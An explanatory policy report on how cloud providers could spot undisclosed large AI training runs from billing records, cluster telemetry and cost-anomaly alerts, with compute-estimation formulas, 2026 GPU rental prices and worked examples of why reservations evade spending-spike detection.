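# Unusual GPU spending as a sign of undisclosed AI training: what cloud providers can detect and audit

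## What an undisclosed training run is and what a cloud provider can see

An AI model like the one behind a chatbot is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training is the computation that sets or changes those numbers. Inference is the computation that uses the finished model, for instance to answer a question. Developers do both on GPUs, chips that carry out huge numbers of simple calculations in parallel. They measure training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as an addition or a multiplication. Many developers rent their GPUs from cloud providers, which record who rented how many chips and for how long in order to bill them.

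Researchers, and some governments, have proposed using those records to find training runs that someone wants to hide. The idea comes from banking, where the institution that handles the money also checks customers' identities and watches for unusual transactions.

### Inside a large training run

In each step of training, the GPUs run a batch of examples through the model (the forward pass), measure the error in its output, work back through the model to find how much each parameter contributed to that error (the backward pass), and adjust the parameters to reduce it. A single GPU could not hold a large model or train it in a reasonable time. Developers therefore spread the work over many GPUs, which have to combine their results at every step before any of them can continue. This requires a very fast shared network, so the same number of GPUs scattered around the world would be much less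 effective.

Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a real training run in unusual detail. Lablup, which makes software for managing GPU clusters, analysed the cluster on which the developer Upstage trained Solar Open, a 102-billion-parameter model, in the second half of 2025. The cluster had 60 servers for training and three spares, each with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs, for a total of 504 GPUs. The scheduling software had to allocate all 60 servers at once or none, because a job with only some of its machines deadlocks at the start. A single slow server held up the whole run. During steady training the GPUs were busy more than 99% of the time, with a short dip about every two and a quarter hours while the machines saved a checkpoint, a copy of the model's state from which training can resume after a failure.

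Failures are routine. Lablup counted 17 in 55 days, and cites Meta's training of the largest Llama 3 model, which had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on up to 16,384 GPUs. Upstage's cluster was small by comparison. *MoFa* (2025), a paper on modelling the performance of training systems, describes large-scale pretraining, the long first stage of training, as typically taking weeks or months on tens of thousands of GPUs.

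Few organisations want to build a facility of that size for a job that ends after two months. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, reported that training compute had grown by a factor of 55 million since 2010, far outpacing the fall in hardware prices, and concluded that most developers could not practically run their own data centres. Some companies have also had a legal reason to rent. According to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), US export controls had barred Chinese companies from buying top AI chips by the middle of the decade, while renting those chips abroad still seemed to be legal.

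### Who rents out the chips

"Compute provider" covers several kinds of business, and what they can see varies. The largest clouds, or hyperscalers, include Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud, and they rent out many kinds of computing, including GPUs. Neoclouds such as CoreWeave and Lambda are newer and mainly rent out GPUs. A reseller buys capacity from another provider and sells it on, sometimes without owning any chips. A data-centre landlord supplies the building, electricity and cooling to a tenant who brings the hardware. The landlord may know little about the computing beyond the size of the power bill.

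One training run can involve several of these at once. A developer may rent from a reseller, who rents from a neocloud, whose servers are in a landlord's data center. Each company in that chain knows its own customer but may not know that customer's customers. A developer may also be its own provider, as Google is, in which case no outside company bills it for computing.

### Three meanings of "undisclosed"

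Much AI training is lawful but unannounced, because developers treat the size and timing of their runs as commercial secrets. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on what they make public and found that training compute was among the subjects on which they were most opaque. Some had become more opaque, such as AI21 Labs, which disclosed a figure of 6 × 10²³ FLOP in 2024 but no longer disclosed its training compute in 2025. Developers also withhold this information about models that anyone can download. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) checked the documentation of 41 open releases and credited only two with reporting the compute of the final training run, though its test was strict and some of the other developers had published GPU-hours or a compute budget without enough explanation to pass. Even so, silence about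 a run is so common that it is hardly evidence of anything, and a detection method that flagged every unannounced run would flag most of the industry.

A published compute figure also doesn't have to match the cloud bill. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, a 2026 technical report, lists GPU-hours for each stage of the released model, about 53,000 in total, but leaves out tests, discarded runs, retries and side experiments. The developer's cloud provider would have charged for those too, so even an honest developer's invoice should be larger than the announced run accounts for.

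A customer can also hide a run from the provider, for example by signing up through a front company or describing a training job as scientific simulation. The false entries in the provider's records are then the ones the customer filled in.

In the remaining case, nobody has reported the run to an authority that requires a report. The duty to report usually applies only above a certain amount of compute, called the reporting threshold. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, set the threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP, and *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) notes that California's law on large AI developers uses the same number. Unless the law also requires the provider to report, the provider may have complete records of such a run while the authority has none.

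In practice, one of these cases can occur without the others. A developer may disclose a run to its provider but not to the regulator, or to the regulator but not to the public. A front company may report the right amount of compute and hide only who the model is for. The law can also change a run's category after the fact. According to National Law Review, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency for export controls, now maintains that the overseas rentals to Chinese companies have been unlawful since 2023. Detection concerns the second and third cases, in which a provider or an authority lacks information it is entitled to have.

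### What the provider's records hold

*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), by Heim, Fist and colleagues, is the standard account of what providers can observe. It is based on six interviews with commercial providers, held between October 2023 and February 2024, and on published privacy policies and data. That evidence is fairly thin and now old, and Heim, Fist and colleagues point out that no major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices usage.

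| Layer | Examples | Does the provider have it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details in the contract | Name, billing address, payment card, IP addresses | Yes | Yes, much of it |
| Billing records | Type and number of GPUs, hours of use | Yes | Very difficult or impossible |
| Cluster data | Electricity use, network traffic between servers | Yes | Yes, by altering the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
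| Chip-level measurements | How busy each GPU's cores and memory are | Some providers collect it | Yes, by altering the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Customer code and data | Training program, dataset, model design | Normally no | Does not arise |

The first two rows come from the same contract, but one is much more reliable than the other. A customer can give a false name, but it can't easily use 10,000 GPUs for a month and be recorded as using 1,000, because the provider counts them.

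A provider can estimate a customer's total computation from billing records by multiplying the chips' top speed by the hours of use and an assumed efficiency. No single job within that total can be larger, so the estimate sets a ceiling on the size of any training run. A threshold as high as 10²⁶ FLOP rules out nearly every customer, since reaching it would take tens of thousands of Nvidia H100 GPUs running for about three months. The bill doesn't show what the computation was for. Heim and colleagues give the example of one set of machines that could equally have done a single large training run, several small ones, or inference for a deployed model. The bill also covers only one provider, and if the customer reserved the GPUs for a fixed period, it would be the same even if the machines stood idle.

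Cluster data narrows the possibilities. Traffic between servers reveals which of them are working on the same job, and a synchronised run like Upstage's has a recognisable pattern of near-constant activity followed by a pause and a burst of writing to storage. Electricity use is less informative. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a long, steady, high power draw could just as well come from climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling. A landlord who can see only the electricity meter could not tell these apart from AI training.

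Counters on the chips give much more detail, including the number of instructions executed. Researchers have built classifiers to guess the type of job from such measurements. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) is a recent example. But the provider must be able to read the counters. It usually runs a layer of its own software on each server, but in a "bare metal" rental the customer is responsible for all the software, while the provider keeps control of the network.

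Cloud providers' terms let them access a customer's code and data only with permission, to keep the cluster working, or under legal compulsion, and Heim and colleagues regard routine access as unacceptable. Without such access, a provider may be fairly sure that a customer is training a large model but not know what the model is for, what data went into it or how capable it will be. Confidential computing, which uses a protected area of the chip, might one day narrow this gap by letting a customer prove a single fact about a job, such as which dataset it used, without revealing anything else. As of 2024, nobody had fully validated it in production.

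An episode from the Solar Open project shows how hard it can be to diagnose a problem from one layer of monitoring data. Loading the training data took more than eight hours when it should have taken minutes. The developer's logs showed only a delay, and each server's storage traffic looked normal. The engineers found the cause, a flood of small scattered reads from 60 servers at once, only after they put application, scheduler, network and storage measurements on a common timeline. They could do that because five companies, including the cloud operator, the developer and the hardware maker, had agreed to share their monitoring data. A provider with a secretive customer wouldn't have the developer's data, and the customer might be trying to mislead it.

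### Four roles for providers

Heim and colleagues propose that cloud providers act as intermediaries between AI developers and governments, in four roles. As securers, they protect models and data against theft. As record keepers, they keep information about customers and their usage, so that an investigator can later connect a run to a real company. As verifiers, they check what customers have told them, for example by comparing a declared purpose with the measurements. As enforcers, they restrict or cut off access when a customer breaks the rules. Reporting to a government is separate from these roles. A provider might hand over records only in response to a legal demand, or the law might require it to report without being asked.

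Providers already do parts of this for their own reasons. They guard their buildings and networks, keep usage records for billing, and close accounts. Checking whether a customer's workload matches its declared purpose is still largely a proposal, and detection depends on it. The study rates this check as likely feasible for large-scale training, but that is the researchers' judgement, and they had not tested it on a working commercial cloud.

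The scheme is attractive because it saves effort. One provider typically serves several AI companies, so a regulator can learn about many developers from a handful of providers, and the providers can ignore the great majority of customers because hardly anyone rents at the relevant scale. This approach suits training better than inference. *Beyond Training* (2026) contrasts the large, identifiable customer who commits to a long job with the stream of small automated requests that a provider would have to sort through to police the use of finished models.

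The efficiency of monitoring training through cloud providers depends on the market staying concentrated and on training staying in one place. Heim and colleagues largely assumed both in 2024, when they wrote that large-scale training required chips in the same location. Rahman argues that newer training methods could let developers reach the same scale on hardware spread over many sites, each too small to attract notice. Several leading developers also run their own data centres or have close financial ties to their provider. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that in those cases the developer and provider have an incentive to collude on false reports.

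### Early warning or confirmation

Egan and Heim expected such a scheme to warn governments of sudden advances in AI capability, as well as keep records. Billing data could give that warning early, because a customer has to arrange for the GPUs before training starts. But at that point the provider knows only that the customer has secured a lot of capacity. Evidence of how the customer is using it builds up during the run, and the total compute used is certain only at the end, when the model already exists.

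In the other, less ambitious use, a regulator who already has good reason to think a company has trained a large model could ask providers to search their records for evidence of the run. This search is far easier because the regulator can tell providers which company to look for and roughly when it trained the model. Some current proposals fit this second use better than the first. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), for example, proposes that providers report each customer's total compute to BIS or to accredited auditors twice a year. A run as long as Meta's 54 days could begin and end between two such reports. It is therefore unclear whether spending data can give early warning of a hidden run or can only confirm a suspicion based on other evidence.

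## Estimating training compute from a cloud bill

The European Commission (2025) set out a formula for turning GPU use into training compute in an annex to its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, because developers have to work out whether their models pass the compute thresholds in EU law:

C = N × L × H × U

The formula is C = N × L × H × U, where C is the training compute in FLOP, N is the number of GPUs, L is the training time in seconds, H is the peak speed of one GPU in operations per second, and U is the utilisation, the fraction of peak speed that the job achieves. If the number of GPUs changes during training, the developer applies the formula to each period and adds up the results. If the cluster mixes chip types, H is the average peak speed, weighted by the number of each type.

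One of the Commission's examples is an unnamed language model whose documentation reports 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 GPUs. With a peak of 989 trillion operations a second and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the formula gives about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP.

### Counting from the model instead

The guidelines also allow developers to calculate compute from the model itself. Language models learn from text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the forward pass, each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition per token, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass costs about twice as much, which brings the total to 6 FLOP per parameter per token:

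C ≈ 6 × P × D

Training a model takes about 6PD FLOP, where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. A model with 3.8 billion parameters trained on 3.3 trillion tokens therefore took about 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters for each token, so for them P should include only the active parameters.

This shortcut works well. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, compared it with a detailed calculation for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. The shortcut gave 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 6% below the detailed figure of 4.06 × 10²⁵. The hardware formula and the model formula agree less closely with each other. Across 23 models for which both could be used, their results typically differed by a factor of about 1.4.

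A cloud provider normally can't use the model formula, because only the customer knows the parameter and token counts. Erben and colleagues recommend that regulators rely mainly on the hardware method, partly because it lets developers keep those details private. They also recommend that developers report figures from both methods so that a regulator can look for mismatches, but this check can't be done on a hidden run because there is no second figure to compare.

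The Commission accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. A developer who reports 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may therefore have used as much as 1.17 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

### From dollars to FLOP

An H100 running at 40% utilisation performs 989 × 10¹² × 0.4 × 3,600 operations in an hour, or about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Reaching 10²⁵ FLOP takes about 7 million GPU-hours, and 10²⁶ takes about 70 million. At an illustrative $2 per GPU-hour, those runs cost $14 million and $140 million. To finish in 90 days, the developer would need about 3,250 GPUs for the smaller run and 32,500 for the larger.

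Two dollars an hour was a reasonable price in 2024. The research organisation Epoch AI used a range of $1.50 to $3 for that year. By the autumn of 2026, $2 was too low for most new customers. On 1 October, the neocloud Nebius raised its on-demand H100 price from $3.85 to $4.50 an hour and its price for the newer B200 from $7.15 to $8.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*. Other customers paid much less. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reported an index of actual neocloud transactions at $2.74 in mid-October, when the median advertised price was $3.53.

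The table repeats the calculation at these prices, again assuming 40% utilisation. The B200 row assumes a peak of 2.25 × 10¹⁵ operations per second in the same 16-bit format as the H100 figure.

| Chip and price per hour | Cost of 10²⁵ FLOP | Cost of 10²⁶ FLOP | GPUs needed for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, illustrative $2.00 | $14 million | $140 million | 32,500 |
| H100, transaction index $2.74 | $19 million | $192 million | 32,500 |
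| H100, median advertised $3.53 | $25 million | $248 million | 32,500 |
| H100, Nebius on demand $4.50 | $32 million | $316 million | 32,500 |
| B200, Nebius on demand $8.50 | $26 million | $262 million | 14,300 |

A customer who needs tens of thousands of GPUs for three months would be unlikely to pay the on-demand price. Nebius offers discounts to customers who reserve large clusters for several months (CNA's *Nebius hikes AI cloud prices again as demand for computing power soars*). Longer commitments can lower the price much further. IREN, another neocloud, told investors in November 2026 that it had signed a five-year contract at $22 million a year per megawatt of computing equipment and a shorter one at more than $40 million (Benzinga's *IREN Q1 2027 Earnings Call Transcript*). The five-year customer also prepaid about 90% of the cost of the GPUs, so it would have paid much of the money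 well before most of the computing took place. On the same call, IREN said it had contracted some H100s at double their original price. Anyone who converted the payments for those H100s into computing at a fixed hourly price would wrongly conclude that the computing had doubled.

It can also be hard to tell which way prices are moving. In late November 2026, the implied B200 price rose 4.7% in a week to $9.52 (EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026)), while SpaceX reportedly cut its rates for chips of the same generation by up to 35% (Benzinga's *Elon Musk's SpaceX Slashes Nvidia Blackwell GPU Rental Rates* (2026)). The following week, S&P Global Energy began publishing daily price assessments for four Nvidia GPUs, arguing that comparable capacity was difficult to price because providers, service types and contracts differed.

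The provider doesn't need to estimate GPU-hours from the bill because, as Heim and colleagues point out, it already has them in its records. Price matters to people who can see only the spending, such as a bank, an investor or a regulator reading a company's accounts.

### How far the estimate can move

Suppose someone learns that a company spent $100 million on H100s in late 2026 and assumes it all went into one training run. The first row below is a middle estimate. Each of the next five rows changes one assumption, and the last two combine these changes.

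| Assumptions | GPU-hours | Compute |
|---|---|---|
| $2.74 an hour, 40% utilisation, 16-bit | 36 million | 5.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Price of $4.50 | 22 million | 3.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Price of $2.00, from an older or longer contract | 50 million | 7.1 × 10²⁵ |
| Utilisation of 20% | 36 million | 2.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Utilisation of 60% | 36 million | 7.8 × 10²⁵ |
| 8-bit arithmetic at twice the speed | 36 million | 1.0 × 10²⁶ |
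| $4.50, 20%, 16-bit | 22 million | 1.6 × 10²⁵ |
| $2.00, 60%, 8-bit | 50 million | 2.1 × 10²⁶ |

The full range spans a factor of 13, from a little above the EU threshold to twice California's threshold of 10²⁶. The extremes are unlikely, since every assumption would have to be wrong in the same direction, but they can't be ruled out from a bill alone. If the run used 16-bit arithmetic and utilisation was between 35% and 45%, prices of $2.74 to $4.50 would give a much narrower range of about 2.8 × 10²⁵ to 5.8 × 10²⁵.

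Utilisation is hard for a cloud provider to work out from outside. Lambda, the neocloud, defines it as the observed FLOP per second divided by the theoretical peak, and calculates the observed figure from the FLOP per token and the tokens processed per second, neither of which a provider normally knows. The GPUs in Upstage's cluster were busy more than 99% of the time, but that doesn't measure utilisation in this sense, because a busy GPU can spend much of its time waiting for data from memory or for an earlier calculation to finish.

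Lambda gives 35–45% as typical for large language-model runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20–60%. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assumed only 15–35% for the first stage of training on H800s, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and connections. They assumed even less for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model produces many attempts at a task and learns from their scores. Their main text gives 5–20% and their appendix 1–10%, which suggests that outsiders know little about this stage.

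The number format matters because halving the number of bits typically doubles a chip's speed. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so an 8-bit run could reach a threshold in about half the GPU-hours of a 16-bit run. The gain may be smaller in practice. Denain and Wu use an 8-bit peak speed only about 1.5 times the 16-bit one. The bill doesn't show which format the customer used. When a GPU runs jobs in several formats at once, Erben and colleagues recommend assuming the smallest, which may overstate the compute.

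A provider that knows the GPU-hours doesn't need to infer them from price, but uncertainty about utilisation and number format still leaves a sixfold range in its compute estimate, far wider than the 30% the Commission allows developers. The GPU-hours still set a firm upper limit on compute. Even at 100% utilisation in 8-bit arithmetic, 10²⁵ FLOP would take about 1.4 million H100-hours, or $3.8 million at the transaction price.

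### One bill, many jobs

So far, the sums have put every GPU-hour into a single run. At real AI companies, most of the money goes elsewhere.

Epoch AI estimated how OpenAI divided its compute spending in 2024, when the company rented nearly all its capacity. Press reports based on documents for investors gave $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute, a cost OpenAI was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed that the last figure represented $2 billion of actual spending in 2024, and added it to the training figure to get $5 billion for research and development (R&D). It then estimated that the final training runs, which directly produced released models, cost roughly $500 million, about 10% of R&D spending and 7% of total compute spending. The rest of the R&D money went on experiments, generating training data, unreleased models and other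 research.

These figures are uncertain. The investor documents dated from September 2024, so they included a forecast for the last quarter. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI estimated the size of the cluster (40,000 to 100,000 H100s) and the length of the run (90 to 165 days), partly from satellite images of a data centre in Arizona. At 40% utilisation, those ranges imply between 1.2 × 10²⁶ and 5.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Converting the entire $5 billion at $2 an hour gives 3.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP, so treating OpenAI's R&D spending as a single training run would have overestimated GPT-4.5's compute by a factor of 6 to 29.

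Denain and Wu, also writing for Epoch AI, later found a similar pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their R&D compute spending before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

| Company | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final training runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax, Q4 2024 to Q3 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, H2 2024 to H1 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

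The MiniMax figure depends heavily on the training cost of one video model, which Denain and Wu could only estimate at between $5 million and $51 million. They also stress that these figures are shares of spending, not compute. Experiments tend to use GPUs less efficiently than a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of total FLOP than of spending.

Applying these percentages to a company suspected of hiding a run would be risky, because a developer that copies proven methods needs fewer experiments and could put much more of its budget into the run itself. MiniMax's higher share fits that idea but Z.ai's doesn't, and Denain and Wu draw no firm conclusion from three companies.

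Reserved GPUs that sit idle can alone cause a large error. A customer that reserves 10,000 H100s for a year pays for 87.6 million GPU-hours. If it trains for 90 days and then leaves them idle, it uses 21.6 million. At 40% utilisation, the estimate based on the bill is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but the real figure is 3.1 × 10²⁵. Hardware failures matter far less. Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that breakdowns during Llama 3's training lowered utilisation by only 1%.

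Even a perfect record of the computing would not match the figure a developer has to calculate under EU law. The European Commission excludes failed experiments whose results the developer discards, safety testing, and calculations repeated to save memory. It includes the computing used to generate private training data, even for examples the developer discards, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computing for all 100.

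The bill can also understate training compute. When a developer builds on an existing model, the compute that went into that model counts towards the new model's total, but another company may have paid for it years earlier. A single provider's bill would then cover only the last stage of training.

### Why a fixed threshold gets cheaper to reach

Chips have tended to deliver more computing per dollar each year, and Erben and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the annual increase is around 30%. At that rate, a run that costs $140 million today would cost about $108 million in a year and $38 million in five years. Lower-precision formats cut the cost further.

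Rental prices rose in 2026, against the 30% trend. Between January and October, rents rose 35% for the H100, 120% for the B200 and 160% for the H200, according to data from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than at the start of the year. The trend is therefore a poor guide to what a customer will pay in any one year. Newer chips can still be the cheaper way to buy computing when rents are high. At Nebius's October prices, a B200 costs 1.9 times as much as an H100 but does 2.3 times as much work at the assumed peak speeds.

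Budgets have grown much faster than chips have improved. Erben and colleagues report that the compute used to train notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. At Nebius's on-demand H100 price, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $300 million, or 0.6% of that. A small company would stand out if it spent that much on GPUs, but the same run could go unnoticed in a large company's ordinary spending.

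As developers find more efficient designs, better data and new training methods, they need less compute to reach the same level of capability, so models just below a fixed compute threshold become more capable over time. OpenAI raised training compute about a hundredfold with each earlier whole-number GPT generation, but used less for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*.

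Part of the shift is towards reinforcement learning and other work after the main training stage. Erben and colleagues estimate that this work took roughly 20% of the compute for R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Reinforcement learning runs at low utilisation, so an hour of it adds few FLOP, but it may add a lot of capability. An investigator who assumed the usual 40% utilisation for those hours would overestimate the compute and might still underestimate the model's capability.

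Whether the threshold should go up or down depends on its purpose. To keep catching models of a given capability, a regulator would have to lower it as algorithms improve, and would then have many more models to examine. Erben and colleagues instead recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10²⁵ FLOP between August 2025 and August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007.

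## How cloud billing and security systems flag unusual GPU use

An estimate of compute is useful only once someone has decided which account to examine. Large cloud providers have too many customers to study each bill by hand, but they already run software that looks for unusual activity, though they didn't design it to find AI training. Some of it monitors spending on the customer's behalf, and the rest protects the provider against fraud and misuse of its machines.

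### Cost alerts for customers

A cost-anomaly tool totals an account's spending over a period, usually a day, and compares the total with a prediction based on the account's past spending. If the gap is large enough, the tool sends an alert.

Amazon's version, AWS Cost Anomaly Detection, runs about three times a day on costs after discounts. AWS warns that its cost data can be up to 24 hours old, so an alert may arrive a day after the usage. The model accounts for weekly and monthly patterns and for natural growth. The tool needs 10 days of history on a service that is new to a customer before it can detect anomalies there. AWS used to compare the costs of an unfinished calendar day with those of complete earlier days, which delayed detection. In November 2025, it switched to a rolling window that compares the latest 24 hours with the equivalent hours on previous days (AWS, 2025).

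The customer chooses how large an anomaly must be to trigger an alert, as an amount of money, a percentage or a combination of the two. In a sample alert published by AWS, expected spending was $300 and actual spending was $1,301, an excess of about 334%. The tool can't calculate a percentage when expected spending is zero. It also bases each anomaly's severity on how regular the account's past spending was, so a small jump in a steady account can rate as severe and a big jump in an erratic one as mild. An AI developer that often starts and stops large experiments has an erratic history, so an extra thousand GPUs would stand out less there than at a company with steady spending.

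Microsoft's *Identify anomalies and unexpected changes in cost* describes how its Azure tool learns from 60 days of usage and forecasts the next day's total with WaveNet, a type of neural network. The tool flags the day if the actual total falls outside an expected range, whose width Microsoft has fixed in advance. Because the model tracks only the subscription's total, a customer who replaced $50,000 of ordinary servers with $50,000 of GPUs might not trigger it. The check runs 36 hours after the day ends, so if spending jumps just after midnight on Monday, the tool examines it at noon on Wednesday and then sends a single email.

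Google's tool compares each project's costs with that project's history. Google Cloud's *View and manage cost anomalies* doesn't name the forecasting model or give the length of history used. The tool sets its own alert thresholds, but customers can change them. It has updated these thresholds daily since October 2025, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Billing release notes*. Standard alerts arrive the next day.

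Google also has a faster alert, still in preview, which uses estimated costs and arrives 20 to 40 minutes after the usage. *Detect early and enforce firmly with Google Cloud's enhanced cost controls* (Nambi, 2026) lists the covered services as the Gemini API, a platform for AI agents, and two services that run customers' code. The list doesn't include Compute Engine, which customers use to rent virtual machines with GPUs, so the fast alerts are better suited to catching runaway spending by a chatbot than by a new training cluster.

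| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Cost after discounts | Total usage of a subscription | Cost at the customer's on-demand rates, before promotional credits |
| History | 10 days for a new service | 60 days | Unpublished |
| Model | Machine learning, type unpublished | WaveNet | Machine learning, type unpublished |
| Threshold | Customer chooses | Microsoft chooses | Automatic, but customer can change it |
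| Delay | Up to 24 hours | 36 hours after the day ends | Next day, or 20–40 minutes for some AI services |
| Who gets the alert | People the customer names | People the customer names | Customer's billing administrators, by default |

Google's cost figure is a better guide than AWS's to how much computing took place. AWS works from net cost, so the end of a discount could look like extra usage even if the customer's GPU use hadn't changed. Google ignores promotional credits, so GPU use paid for with free credits still registers as spending.

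All three companies present these tools as protection against surprise bills. AWS (2020) announced its version as a way to "minimize unintentional spend". The alerts go to the customer, and none of the three guides describes a route from an alert to a regulator. AWS customers can opt out, and Google invites customers to mark an anomaly as an expected increase so that its model can adapt. A developer secretly training a model has planned the expense and would have no reason to report it as a surprise.

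Palo Alto Networks, a security company, built its own detector using 13 months of billing data and a forecasting method called ARIMA+, according to Google Cloud. The company also gave the model a calendar of known spikes. A cloud provider could run the same kind of model for its own purposes, but it would know less about the customer's plans. Without such a calendar, it would have to investigate many increases that the customer could easily explain.

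### A spike and a reservation

Two hypothetical customers show why a search for unusual spending could miss a large training run. The first spends an average of $40,000 a day, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much its spending normally varies) of $4,000. One day it spends $90,000, which is 12.5 standard deviations above the average, and any sensible detector would flag it.

The second customer reserves 4,096 H100 GPUs at $2 per GPU per hour. It pays 4,096 × $2 × 24 = $196,608 every day, whether or not it uses them, so its daily spending doesn't spike after the first day.

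| | Customer with a spike | Customer with a reservation |
|---|---|---|
| Normal daily spending | $40,000 | $196,608 |
| Spending on the day of the check | $90,000 | $196,608 |
| Distance from normal | 12.5 standard deviations | None |
| GPU-hours in question, at $2 each | 25,000 extra in one day | 8.8 million over 90 days |
| Compute at 40% utilisation | 3.6 × 10²² FLOP | 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The second customer could train a model above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days. Only the first customer gets an alert, though its extra spending would buy about 1/350 as much computing.

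The start of the reservation might trigger an alert, since the account goes from nothing to almost $200,000 a day. But a tool that needs 10 days of history can't detect anomalies in a new service until that period has passed, and by then $196,608 a day is the normal amount. The tool could then rate an unexpected $500 storage charge as a more serious anomaly than the GPU cluster. If the customer pays in advance, the only spike may be a single large payment before any training starts.

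A sustained spike also stops looking unusual as the model learns from it. If the first customer kept spending $90,000 a day, that spending would fill a model's entire 60-day history after two months. Slow growth is harder to judge. AWS said in 2020 that its model could detect gradual increases while allowing for a customer's organic growth, but a successful AI company's bill could fit either description. When Google improved its separate cost forecasts in June 2025, it gave new AI spending as an example of a trend the forecasts should adapt to. This is sensible for budgeting, but it also means that a growing AI bill soon stops looking unusual.

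Lowering the threshold would catch more small changes but produce more false alarms. Suppose a provider monitored 100,000 accounts and flagged any whose daily spending was more than three standard deviations above the prediction. Even if the prediction errors followed a bell curve, about 135 accounts would be flagged by chance every day. Real cloud spending probably has more extreme days than a bell curve allows, so the number would be higher, and the flagged accounts still wouldn't include the customer with the reservation.

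Providers can therefore identify the largest runs from contracts. A provider that sorted its customers by the number of GPUs they had reserved would find the second customer immediately. For a threshold as high as 10²⁵ FLOP, checking which customers have enough GPUs for long enough to reach it makes more sense than checking whose spending has changed.

A contract, like the bill, doesn't show whether the GPUs are in use. Nambi explains that fixed commitment fees continue at the same rate even when one of Google's new spending caps halts a customer's usage. A provider could tell an unused reservation from an active one if it kept records of reservation use. Google evidently does, since it has recommended since June 2024 that customers change or delete certain Compute Engine reservations they haven't used for at least seven days.

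### Quotas, fraud and stolen accounts

Providers also have their own reasons to watch for unusual use. Before renting a large cluster, a customer may have to request a higher quota, the limit on how many machines of a given type an account can run. The provider can then ask who the customer is and what the machines are for before providing them.

A quota request can look legitimate even when an intruder makes it. The forensics site dfir.ch analysed an attack in which intruders took over an Azure administrator's account that had no multi-factor authentication. They asked Microsoft's support staff for higher quotas, then mined cryptocurrency using a service for running large batches of jobs. Checking the customer's identity alone wouldn't have exposed them, because the account belonged to a real customer. One case can't show how often quota reviews stop abuse, but it does show that reviewers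 can't distinguish a thief from a growing business by the size of a request alone.

Cloud providers have more experience detecting cryptocurrency mining than any other misuse of computing power. Miners earn coins by doing large amounts of computation, but renting cloud machines usually costs more than the coins are worth, so miners have an incentive to use someone else's account or avoid paying the bill. Microsoft's Defender Experts, a team of security analysts, observed large-scale campaigns against poorly secured student and pay-as-you-go accounts on Azure. In the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast episode *Microsoft's CVP of Fraud on Combating Ecosystem Abuse*, Kelly Bissell, introduced as the company's head of fraud, discussed changes to Azure policy and efforts to stop people from fraudulently obtaining computing power for mining.

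Microsoft reports attacks that cost the targeted organisations more than $300,000 in computing fees. In another case, the US Agency for International Development (USAID) incurred nearly $500,000 in Azure charges, according to SC Media's *USAID subjected to cryptojacking, documents reveal*. Microsoft found that the attackers had guessed their way into an administrator account in a test environment and used it to create a second account before they began mining. An investigator of a past training run would also need to trace who had created what, as Microsoft did here.

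Even a loss that size is small compared with the cost of a large training run. $500,000 buys about 142,000 GPU-hours at $3.53 an hour, the median advertised H100 price in October 2026. At 40% utilisation, that gives 2 × 10²³ FLOP, a fiftieth of the EU threshold. Training a very large model on stolen accounts would require far more computing than this, on machines with a fast shared network.

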